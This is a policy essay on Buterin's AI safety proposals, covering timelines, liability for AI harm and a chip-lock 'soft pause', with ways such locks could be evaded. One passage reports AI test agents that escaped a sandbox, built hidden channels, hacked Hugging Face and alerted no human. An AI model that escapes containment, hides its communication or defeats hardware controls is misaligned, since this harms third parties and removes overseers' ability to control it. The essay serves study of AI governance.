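A conditional policy can make sense even to someone who considers the condition unlikely. A person who gives short timelines one chance in ten has good reason to want emergency powers ready, since preparing them is far less disruptive than using them. The same person could reasonably oppose stopping AI development today, because that would cause the full disruption whether or not timelines turned out to be short. The objection therefore supports different measures at different levels of confidence, and Buterin's answer relies on this. But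 he did not say how confident he would have to be before moving from liability to the stronger measure.

Buterin was already worried about the dangers of AI before the 2025 essay. In 2023 he argued that AI could cause extinction, raised the possibility of banning the most advanced research and allowed for some government intervention. In a passage that Nielsen quotes, he reported that a ten-year delay beat a monopoly in all nine of his polls, and by at least two to one in seven of them. Nielsen noted that people who follow Buterin tend to be interested in alternatives to state-run money and could be expected to vote against a monopoly. The polls are therefore poor evidence about the public, but they show that Buterin was thinking about a long delay in 2023.

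The disagreement over timelines was not new to him either. In 2025 he illustrated it with a 2023 chart from Zuzalu, a temporary community in Montenegro. His stated estimate of the danger had also fallen by the time of the 2024 interview, so the record up to then shows no sign of growing alarm.

In 2023 these worries led Buterin mainly to advise builders to make tools that extend human thought and to stay away from independent superintelligence. In 2025 he responded to the same worries by keeping that advice and adding measures that governments could impose on builders who ignore it.

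### Where timelines stand in late 2026

Counting from January 2025, the critics' timeline has AGI arriving at the start of 2028 and superintelligence at the start of 2031. Buterin's five-year case ends a year before that, in January 2030. Nearly two years have passed since January 2025, and forecasters still disagree by decades.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, now has timelines near the short end of the range. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development" (November 2026), he wrote that he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of AI progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

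The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In "AI researchers debate what we should do next", a debate Patel published later that month, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. But he also saw about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself fast enough to surpass every human expert before 2029. Buterin's conditional approach suits this kind of forecast well, because the median leaves about fourteen years to build defenses, but a 20% chance of having less than three is far too high to leave without a plan.

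The longest estimates come from "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines" (June 2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey conducted in April and May. The panel estimated when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens within the century, the median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster, a person with a strong record of accurate predictions, said 2047. Both dates would leave more than twenty years to develop defenses.

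The panel answered before the autumn's results in mathematics, which may partly explain why its forecast differs from Patel's. The choice of milestone also matters, because an AI could far surpass people in mathematics and still fail the panel's test if it couldn't run a small business. Wiblin (2026) considers this gap between AI's performance on clean and messy work one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. The best attempts to measure it are unusual experiments, including simulated vending machines and a real café where AI managers have to handle staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

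The timelines objection, though, depends on when AI can do serious harm, which may be before it can do every job. An AI that cannot manage a café may still be able to break into computers. Wiblin recorded his episode on 3 July 2026, shortly before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Defenses against such attacks have to be ready well before the panel's milestone, so even a forecaster who agrees with the panel about 2050 should not assume that society has until then to prepare.

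Buterin has continued to treat the arrival date of superintelligence as unknown. *Creador de Ethereum expone los 2 posibles escenarios ante el avance* (RT en Español, 2026) summarized his 11 July 2026 post on X, in which he described a deep division between people who think superintelligence could arrive before 2040 and people who regard AI as one more ordinary technology. He was not sure which group was right. He was open to slowing or pausing AI if circumstances justified it, but worried about proposals that would leave control with a few governments or large companies. In the meantime he favored work on cryptography and secure software, which is useful in either case.

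He also proposed that the two sides agree in advance on indicators that AI is creating serious risks, such as an economic crisis or a large-scale threat to security. This would begin to fill the gap in his conditional policy, since people who disagree about the future might still agree on what would change their minds. But an economic crisis can have many causes, and the two sides would argue about whether AI was to blame. More seriously, such indicators may appear only after great harm. If the LessWrong critics are right that the first failure could be final, a useful indicator has to give warning beforehand, for example by measuring what AI systems can do in tests.

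By November the two positions in Buterin's account had moved. In his reply to Scott Alexander, the cautious school now expects a change as big as the industrial revolution, but one in which AI does not yet replace everything humans do. Buterin restates the timelines objection as the view of the other school, which thinks superintelligence able to destroy the world may be less than three years away. Even if AI does not take over, people in this school expect dangers to computer security, politics and public health that society will need "much more time to adapt to". Buterin did not say he had joined the second school, and he claimed only "medium confidence" in anything he wrote. One of the essay's six parts asks how he would approach AI safety if he believed more strongly in superintelligence and were more opposed to *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run.

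Buterin still wants public access to AI models, together with distributed defenses, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026). He argues that publishing models reduces the advantage of closed laboratories and gives more people access to defensive tools. Those people will have time to use the tools if superintelligence is decades away, but publication is much riskier if it is three years away, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

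## Legal liability for AI harm

The first measure Buterin would accept is *liability*, the legal duty to pay for harm one caused or failed to prevent. He liked it because it is general, so lawmakers do not have to guess which kind of AI will do the damage. He noted that libertarian-leaning economists often support liability for the same reason. California had recently tried a more specific approach.

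### Why rules about training cost go stale

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered AI models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of compute to train, as well as modified versions of those models if the modification cost over $10 million. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, test whether a model could help cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, keep the ability to shut it down, hire outside auditors, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who took too little care. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

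Many opponents called the bill a threat to open-source AI. Buterin disagreed, because the thresholds were so high that even Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model, probably fell below them. He objected instead that the bill, like most regulation, was too closely tailored to the technology of its time. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, had just trained V3, a model nearly as good as the best, for about $6 million. Costs were also shifting from training to use. OpenAI's o1, for example, does much of its computing while answering, so a cheaply trained model of this kind could become more capable just by running longer.

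The $6 million figure covers only V3's final training run. In its technical report, DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. The company said this left out its earlier research and experiments, so the figure greatly understates the cost of developing such a model from nothing. But Buterin's example still counts against SB 1047, because the bill used almost the same measure, counting only the compute for training at average cloud prices. V3 was also far below the bill's compute threshold. A common estimate is six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. V3 had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold.

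Newsom gave a related reason in his veto message, writing that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the largest ones and that the bill didn't take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Liability avoids both problems, but nobody knows exactly what "reasonable care" means for a new technology until a court has ruled on it, whereas a developer can check a model against a numerical threshold before training starts.

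Buterin was also cautious because he thought militaries were the most likely culprits in a superintelligence disaster. He cited the last half-century of biosecurity as evidence that militaries are willing to do frightening things and can easily make mistakes. Governments normally exempt their own armed forces, and the companies that work closely with them, from safety rules. Buterin admitted that liability, his first measure, has the same gap. In the United States the gap extends to contractors, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) that people generally cannot sue over a design flaw in military equipment if the maker followed the government's precise specifications.

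### Users, deployers and developers

Buterin preferred to place liability on users, because they decide what to do with a model and its developer often cannot predict what that will be. Users who have to pay for damage have good reason to choose AI that keeps checking what they want, which he called "mecha suits for the human mind", and to avoid agents that run by themselves for long periods and might do something catastrophic that nobody asked for. User liability would make autonomous agents a greater financial risk and push the market toward the tools he had recommended in 2023.

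He also thought it would do less damage to openness. A developer that must pay for any harm its customers cause will be tempted to keep its models secret, demand identity documents, monitor conversations, and refuse service to whole regions.

The classic objection to holding users liable is that a user may be poor or anonymous, so nobody pays for a catastrophe. Buterin granted that the objection was valid and that somebody with money had to have a reason to be careful, but he replied that the average customer of an AI company is big enough to be held liable. A bank or a hospital will want assurance that a product won't get it sued, so developers will have to provide that assurance. This is plausible for ordinary accidents at work, but much less so for an engineered disease, where one reckless user who doesn't care about product safety is enough. Even careful customers can't inspect how a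 company trained its model, so they may not notice a flaw that appears only in rare situations.

Deployers, the companies that offer a model as a service, often have the money to pay damages. They can also choose a safer model, look for suspicious use and cut off a customer, and liability would give them a reason to do all three (including, unfortunately, the monitoring that Buterin wanted to avoid). But a person who downloads an open-weight model needs no deployer. Buterin considered this manageable because the most powerful models would probably be closed. If they turned out to be open, he wrote, deployer liability would do little good but also little harm. That should reassure people who worry that liability would hurt open-source software, but it does not address the danger from an open model. Closed models still lead in late 2026, but the best open ones are only some months behind, and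 attackers have begun to use cheap open models, according to CyberScoop's "UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks" (November 2026).

Developers choose how to train a model, what to test and when to release it, so liability gives them a reason to take care at stages that nobody else can influence. Open weights complicate developer liability too, because someone else can retrain a published model to do what its developer had forbidden. Buterin thought the need for retraining would slow such people down a little, and otherwise gave the same answer as for deployers. He did not discuss foreign developers. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and an American court would struggle to collect damages from the companies that made them.

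For both groups, Buterin suggested a general principle, a "tax" on control. People could build things they don't control, or build things they do control and use perhaps 20% of that control for purposes the law sets. The principle suits a blockchain such as Ethereum, which nobody is supposed to be able to control. But an AI developer could escape the tax by publishing a model's weights and giving up control of it, so the developer's duty would end just when nobody could stop the model. A court could prevent this by treating the decision to publish as something the developer controlled. That seems right, but it would bring back much of the burden on open-source developers that Buterin was trying to avoid.

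### When the defendant cannot pay

The problem of shallow pockets affects companies as well as individual users. Suppose a company can take a precaution that costs $3 million and cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. The expected harm, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability, falls from $10 million to $5 million. This reduction is worth more than the precaution costs, so the company ought to take the precaution. If it has at least $1 billion to lose, liability gives it a financial reason to do so.

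A company with only $100 million cannot lose more than that, however large the accident. The precaution would lower its expected loss from $1 million to $0.5 million but cost $3 million, so the company will skip it. A company would need $600 million to break even on the precaution, because 0.5% of $600 million is $3 million.

| Company | Expected cost without the precaution | Expected cost with it | Saving | Worth $3 million? |
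|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million to lose | $1 million | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | No |
| $600 million to lose | $6 million | $3 million | $3 million | Break-even |
| $1 billion or more to lose | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million | Yes |
| $100 million to lose, fully insured, insurer checks | $10 million premium | $5 million premium | $5 million | Yes |
| $100 million to lose, fully insured, insurer cannot check | $10 million premium | $10 million premium | Nothing | No |

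Buterin's remedy was to look for a richer party along the chain to hold liable. The insured rows show another remedy, requiring every company to buy cover for the whole $1 billion. If the insurer charges the expected loss and can verify the precaution, the small company faces the same choice as the large one. If the insurer can't tell careful customers from careless ones, it charges them all the same premium, and the incentive to take the precaution disappears.

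Insurers usually set prices from past claims, but there have been no AI catastrophes to base them on. A $10 million premium is also a lot for a company worth $100 million. If the company closes because its product can't earn enough to cover the cost of its risk, the system has worked as intended. But an insurer that overestimates the risk will drive out small companies and leave the market to large ones that can cover their own losses, which d/acc is supposed to prevent.

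Some disasters are also too large to insure. American nuclear plants have to carry private insurance and pay into a common pool after a large accident, but the Price-Anderson Act caps their total liability, and above the cap victims depend on Congress. No pool could cover a disaster on the scale Buterin feared from superintelligence, and if humanity went extinct, no one would be left to pay or receive compensation.

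Courts could still award very large damages for any smaller accidents that come before a catastrophe. Robin Hanson, the economist who shared the Devcon panel with Buterin, proposed this in "Foom Liability" (2023). A court would multiply the damages by a fixed factor for each of several warning signs that contributed to the harm, such as deception by the AI, careless monitoring, or theft of other people's property. If the factor were two and four warning signs were present, a company would owe $16 million for a $1 million loss. This gives companies a reason to prevent accidents that might grow into a catastrophe, but only if smaller accidents come first.

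### The owners of hijacked equipment

Buterin thought too little attention had gone to one group of well-resourced defendants, the owners and operators of equipment that an AI takes over, for example by hacking it. They would be liable if the AI used the equipment in the course of doing something catastrophic. Computing and biology companies everywhere would then have a reason to make their systems secure.

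Making owners liable for vulnerable equipment fits d/acc better than any of Buterin's other proposals. Someone who leaves a server unprotected spends too little on security because strangers bear part of the losses from an attack. Liability would correct that without a central agency choosing which defenses to buy. It would also answer part of Nielsen's complaint about money, because the owners would pay for the defenses.

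The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a useful test. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of an unreleased model, without the filters that stop its public products from doing dangerous cyber work. The agents' only route to the internet was supposed to be through an internal copy of Artifactory, a software tool. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) gives the chronology from a lawsuit over the incident. The agents turned Artifactory into a hidden message board, used a flaw in it to reach the internet by 26 May, and took administrator control of it on 26 June. OpenAI took that copy offline on 5 July and resumed the tests two days later. The agents then built another message board.

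On 10 and 11 July, agents used leaked Hugging Face credentials to request access to private datasets. They then uploaded a malicious dataset that made the company's servers reveal more credentials. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one small part of its system to having administrative access across several clusters of computers. About 700 agents took part. Some wrote in their reasoning that the conduct was unethical, but none tried to alert a human.

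Hugging Face caught the intrusion with its own AI systems and reconstructed more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions within hours, according to the Free Press Journal's *What Happened In The Hugging Face Data Breach*. OpenAI has said it learned what its agents had done only when Hugging Face told it.

Buterin's rule would not have applied to this break-in, because the agents did not cause a catastrophe. If they had used the captured servers to shut down a network of hospitals, Hugging Face would have owed the hospitals money, even though it was itself a victim of the attack.

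Whether that is fair depends on what Hugging Face could have done. If it could easily have found and canceled the leaked credentials, a penalty for failing to do so would make the next attack harder. But *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, its agents also exploited a previously unknown vulnerability. No owner can patch a flaw that nobody has found. At most, a penalty would encourage owners to search harder for such flaws, which university laboratories, unlike large cloud companies, often cannot afford to do. Small operators might then move everything to the large companies, so a rule meant to strengthen decentralized defense could concentrate control of the machines.

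Holding the owner of the hijacked servers liable creates a further problem if the owner's share reduces the AI company's share. If a court splits the $1 billion equally between them, the $3 million precaution saves the AI company $2.5 million instead of $5 million, so even a very rich company will skip it.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, rejects shifting such costs at all. He argues in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that people who rely on connected computers should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. His principle is good for deciding who should compensate the victims, but it would leave the servers as vulnerable as before, and the next attacker may be a criminal whom no court can find.

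The two aims are compatible if the AI company still pays the whole cost of the accident and the owner pays a separate fine for neglecting a known, affordable precaution that would have protected other people. Courts would also need to be lenient with owners who report a break-in quickly. Otherwise a company in Hugging Face's position would have a reason to keep quiet. If Hugging Face had done so, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover that it had lost control of its agents.

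### Liability in court

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user, so nobody has to divide responsibility among the three. That makes it easier than most of the cases Buterin had in mind. Even so, Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reported that Anthropic regarded liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question.

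A California law in force since January 2026 already settles part of this question by barring people who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, or that somebody else shares the fault. A case could therefore still involve a dispute about the victim's security, much like the one Buterin's rule would create.

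Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, relied on the new law when it sued OpenAI on 29 September, accusing the company of breaking California's computer crime statute. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reported that the group also criticized OpenAI for leaving outsiders to bear the harm from its unsafe decisions. The group cited a letter in which OpenAI and other technology companies urged organizations to prioritize cyber defense.

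The suit shows that liability depends on somebody being willing to sue. Hugging Face was the obvious plaintiff but had not sued, and the nonprofit's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that there were "structural reasons" for this. To sue, the nonprofit had to show that it had been injured itself. Bot Mutiny reports that the nonprofit cited dozens of hours its staff had spent briefing regulators and the public. It asked for court orders but not damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

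A state can sue without waiting for the victim to do so. Bonta sued on 16 November, calling OpenAI's practices a public nuisance and asking a judge to order changes to them, impose civil penalties and make the company give up any profits from them. These remedies suit a near miss better than compensation does. The damage at Hugging Face may have been small compared with what such agents could do, and compensation for it alone might hardly affect a company of OpenAI's size.

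Foreseeability is central to the state's case. California's Attorney General alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and missed signs that they had escaped. He adds that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Boone, OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. That complaint may be fair, but it doesn't help OpenAI argue that the problem was unforeseeable.

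Florida is testing a different theory in its suit over ChatGPT's effects on the public. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reports that the suit's ten claims include two for negligence and two for product liability. Unlike negligence, product liability can make a company pay for a defect even if it was careful. Florida also named Sam Altman personally, which would put an executive at risk as well as the company.

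In all these cases, there is a company to sue. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, points out that corporate liability does not cover AI agents without an owner. Such an agent might have no identifiable user or deployer, and its developer might have lost track of it years earlier. But it would still have to run on somebody's computer, so Buterin's rule about hijacked equipment might be the only one of his proposals that would leave anyone to sue.

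A court may also take years to decide a lawsuit like California's, and Buterin's worst-case scenario allowed only five years in all. Until the court rules, liability can influence developers only through what they expect the ruling to be.

### What the new state laws require

After the veto of SB 1047, state legislatures kept its disclosure requirements but mostly left out its liability provisions. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' "New York RAISE Act" (November 2026), it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes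 effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it in "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

None of this replaces liability, because a company can publish its plans, report an accident on time and still leave the victims with the losses. The fines are also small. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, less than the $3 million cost of the precaution in the example above.

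The laws could make liability more effective, though. To decide whether a developer was careless, a court needs to know what happened and what the developer had promised to do. Bonta accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies, but also complains that it answered his subpoenas with little beyond blog posts, public information and redacted messages. Published frameworks, prompt incident reports and outside audits would give future plaintiffs more evidence and help insurers distinguish careful developers from careless ones.

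New York's revenue threshold also avoids the fault that Buterin found in SB 1047, because it will not become outdated as training gets cheaper. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory with $100 million and a very capable model would be exempt from New York's main requirements, and the threat of a lawsuit deters this kind of company least.

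## A reserve power to cut AI computing capacity

In January 2025 Buterin wrote that if he became convinced that the world needed something more "muscular" than liability, he would choose a *soft pause*, a cut of 90 to 99% in the computing power available for AI worldwide. The cut would come at a critical moment and last one or two years, to give people more time to prepare.

That condition applied to building the power as well as to using it. This is risky if the equipment takes years to install, because anyone who waits to be convinced before starting will have to wait years for it to be ready. By December 2025 Buterin no longer seemed to insist on the condition. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on data centers, Buterin replied, according to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*, that policymakers and engineers should work on a "pause button"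 for later emergencies instead of slowing AI now.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) had already recommended a "symmetric international off-switch" that the United States, Britain, China and other countries would build together. Buterin added a mechanism meant to make such a switch hard to cheat.

### Permission that expires every week

The simple way to create this power is to register AI hardware, keep track of where it is, and order the owners to turn it off. Buterin mentioned this approach and then described one that depends less on obedience:

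1. Manufacturers build a small trusted chip into all industrial-scale AI hardware.
2. Each week, three major international bodies sign a message that permits the hardware to run. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check.
3. The trusted chip checks for all three signatures and lets the hardware run for another week.
4. If any of the bodies does not sign, the hardware stops when the current permission runs out.

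Requiring chips to renew their permission to run is a more reliable way to stop them than sending a command. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown location. But such a chip can't receive new permission either, so it will stop when its current permission expires, without anyone having to find it.

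All three bodies have to sign for the machines to keep running, so a government can't keep them on by gaining control of only one or two bodies. At least one body must have no military ties, which matters because Buterin thought militaries were the most likely to cause a disaster.

In an ordinary legal shutdown, a government can exempt its own army or a favored company, and each exemption makes the next one easier to demand. The signatures in Buterin's scheme would not name any device, so a signature that keeps one machine running would also work on every other machine, and either all of them would run or none would. The three bodies could still secretly give an army the week's signatures while everybody else's machines stopped. To prevent this, the trusted chip could optionally require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures are on a public blockchain, where anyone else could copy them.

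Buterin left out consumer hardware because he did not want kill switches in people's laptops. He also did not want to force small countries to take part, and a target of cutting 90 to 99% of capacity leaves room for both exceptions. He expected the nuisance of having to go online every week to discourage governments from extending the scheme to consumers. This is a weak safeguard, because most phones and laptops go online every day.

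### How many years a cut would undo

According to *Data Insights*, a series of short studies by the research group Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Total capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year. The number of years of growth that a cut would undo is the logarithm of the cut divided by the logarithm of yearly growth. At 2.5-fold growth, a tenfold cut would undo about 2.5 years (log 10 / log 2.5), and a hundredfold cut would undo about 5.

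Other measures of AI computing have grown faster, so the same cut undoes less time:

| What is growing | Growth per year | Undone by a 90% cut | Undone by a 99% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of chips sold | 2.5× | 2.5 years | 5.0 years |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6× | 1.5 years | 3.0 years |
| Compute for the largest language model training runs | 5× | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |

The 5× figure comes from Epoch AI's estimate of the trend since 2020. Capacity to run agents has grown faster than raw computing power, largely because newer chips are better suited to running them. If the danger comes from large numbers of agents, a tenfold cut sets that capacity back by only a year and a half.

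The figures also assume steady growth, but Epoch AI estimates that chip sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023. A hundredfold cut at the end of 2026 would therefore take the hardware back about four years, to around the release of ChatGPT.

But a pause would not undo earlier advances in software. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) warns that better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability, which would soon make any fixed limit on training outdated. The same progress would weaken a soft pause. If training became three times as efficient each year, the ninefold gain after two years would almost offset a tenfold cut in hardware. A pause would slow this progress, since researchers need computers to test their ideas, but they could still come up with new ones.

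The effect is even larger for tasks AI can already do. Epoch AI found that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Cheaper hardware explains part of the drop, but even at the slowest rate, one year of progress would nearly cancel a 90% cut in computing capacity for these tasks.

The cut would also leave trained models intact, and running one takes far less computing than training it. Anyone with a copy of a model and some exempt hardware could keep using it. If that model is already dangerous, the cut would limit how many copies can run and how fast, but it would not remove the danger.

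The remaining hardware might even be enough to train new models. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. A 99% cut would leave about 200,000. If these were all Nvidia H100s, the usual unit of AI computing, they would equal the largest data center in Epoch AI's records for February 2025. Training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second each, 200,000 chips could repeat that training in about ten weeks.

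This only works if somebody can gather the remaining chips or link them over long distances. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Such models are small by current standards, so scattered chips are still much less useful than a single large site. Inspectors enforcing a 99% cut should therefore worry more about one hidden cluster than about thousands of exempt workstations.

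Ending the halt would be dangerous too. If factories kept making chips through a two-year halt and the amount of hardware kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the world would have about six times as much hardware when the signatures resumed, and all of it would start in the same week. Computing capacity in use would jump suddenly instead of growing gradually over two years, unless governments also limited chip production or the signatures allowed only part of full speed at first.

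### Chips already in use

A lock on new AI chips would not restrict old ones. Suppose that every new chip has a lock from a certain day and nobody adds locks to the rest. If total computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, the old chips will make up 40% of it after one year, 16% after two, and 10% after two and a half. A 90% cut is possible only at that point, and a 99% cut is possible only after five years. These periods match those in the first row of the table because a halt would return the world to the unlocked hardware it had on the first day. The wait would be somewhat shorter because old chips wear out.

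Designing the lock also takes time. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop controls that measure and limit a chip's use, and that these controls would take another four years to spread widely. Even if firms began in December 2026 and took only 18 months, the first locked chips would appear in mid-2028 and a 90% cut would be possible at the end of 2030. In Buterin's worst case, superintelligence arrives by January 2030. The weekly signatures are therefore poorly suited to the emergency that led him to propose them, unless engineers can add locks to chips already in use.

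Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a secure processor that would sit beside an AI chip and control what it does, inside a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. They think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing hardware. Fitting millions of these processors would take longer.

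Cutting the electricity is faster. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a shutdown reliable once the chips are in monitored sites, where an operator can cut the power to all of them from one point. Ownership is concentrated enough to make this practical. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But if only those five complied, 29% would keep running. Compute would fall about 3.4-fold, undoing some 16 months of growth in chip sales. Shutting off the power also brings back the problem of exemptions, because an official decides which buildings lose power.

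A critic on social media told Buterin that no such cut would happen without military enforcement. Coinlive reported that Buterin agreed it would be very hard, but said the same is true of almost every proposal for dealing with powerful AI.

### Hardware that nobody can find

Hidden data centers are less of a problem for a chip lock than for a power cut, because a locked chip still needs the weekly signatures to run, wherever it is. The danger comes from hidden chips without working locks.

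Koopmanschap and Barten report that the owners of 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips are known. They attribute another 1.12 million to China and expect about a million, or 5% of the total, to remain unaccounted for after further tracing. If inspectors never found those chips, a 90% cut could still succeed because it allows for two million outside the scheme, but a 99% cut would fail because it allows for only 200,000. With the records that exist today, only the lower end of Buterin's range is realistic.

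Smuggling makes the records less reliable. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. If each chip and its share of the server cost roughly $30,000, $3 billion would buy about 100,000 chips, half the number that a 99% cut would still allow.

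Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can find data centers only above about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s. A site of that size needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a small building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like a hotel's or a hospital's, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter shipping container. An automated classifier of satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four of the smaller ones. These results are for sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately concealed sites with even 100,000 H100s, though they think hiding one would be difficult.

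Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. Tracking is easier because very few factories can make advanced chips. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's designs account for over 60% of AI computing capacity, and Google's and Amazon's for much of the rest. A registry would give each chip an ID and record every time it is sold or moved.

After a chip is sold, it can help prove where it is. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. Light travels 3,000 kilometers in 10 milliseconds, and the signal has to travel both ways, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometers away. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. The H100 already has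 security hardware that could produce the replies, so these checks could begin with chips now in use. But Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracts a chip's key can answer from somewhere else. A slow reply may also be due to a bad connection rather than distance.

### A lock that resists its owner

The owner of a locked chip physically holds it and may have years to attack it. A single trusted chip is an obvious target, so Petrie instead proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across each AI chip, each controlling an operation the chip needs. An attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the surrounding circuits. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100.

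Petrie's blocks also prevent the reuse of old licenses. Each block generates a random number, called a nonce, and accepts only a license signed for that number. Each license adds to an allowance that falls with every operation, and the block stops its part of the chip when the allowance reaches zero.

Buterin's weekly signatures can't be tied to one chip's number, because the same signatures have to work on every chip. His trusted chip therefore needs a clock that stays reliable inside the owner's building. Without one, someone could store a machine for a year, then feed it the 52 signatures it had missed and run it for a year during the halt. Petrie's method needs no clock, but the people who hold the keys must be trusted not to license some chips and ignore others, which is the favoritism Buterin wanted to rule out.

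Petrie mainly wants to stop a secret project with perhaps $1 billion from unlocking more than 10,000 chips. Unlocking 10,000 chips would hardly matter to a soft pause, since they are 0.05% of the total. A government is more dangerous because it may help design the chips, add a secret way around the lock, or know of weaknesses in the cryptography. Petrie suggests combining several kinds of block and taking apart a sample of finished chips to look for changes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the security problems of such hardware as severe and unsolved, and warns that a flaw could mean replacing millions of expensive chips.

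Ansari reviewed 20 proposed hardware controls in April 2026 and rated how close each was to use. The ones that bear most on a soft pause are:

| Control | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Inspectors who visit data centers | Usable now |
| Power readings that reveal large computing sites | Usable now, but only roughly |
| A registry of chips | Needs engineering, no new science |
| Location checks by signal delay | Needs engineering; a version that resists tampering needs research |
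| Chips that stop when a license expires | Needs research; no working prototype |
| Large training runs that need several parties' signatures | Speculative; no prototype |

Buterin's design combines the last two, and parts of it exist in products. The H100 can check that its own software is genuine, and Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock. But neither product has to withstand a government that owns the machine and wants to keep it running.

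### False alarms and lost keys

Any one of the three bodies could stop all the locked AI hardware in the world by not signing. Suppose each has a 1% chance in a given year of wrongly failing to sign because of a false alarm, a lawsuit or a cyberattack. The chance of at least one mistaken halt would then be about 3% a year and 26% over ten years. If two signatures were enough to keep the hardware running, a mistaken halt would require two bodies to fail at the same time, and the ten-year risk would drop to about 0.3%.

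Buterin's rule, which requires all three signatures, does better in a real emergency than a rule requiring two. Suppose each body has a 30% chance of signing when it should refuse, because it doubts the warning or gives in to pressure. The hardware would keep running 2.7% of the time under Buterin's rule and 21.6% of the time under the other. These figures assume that the bodies err independently, although a convincing false alarm would probably mislead all three. Requiring every signature is the better choice if a missed catastrophe is far worse than a mistaken halt and the bodies can end a mistaken halt quickly.

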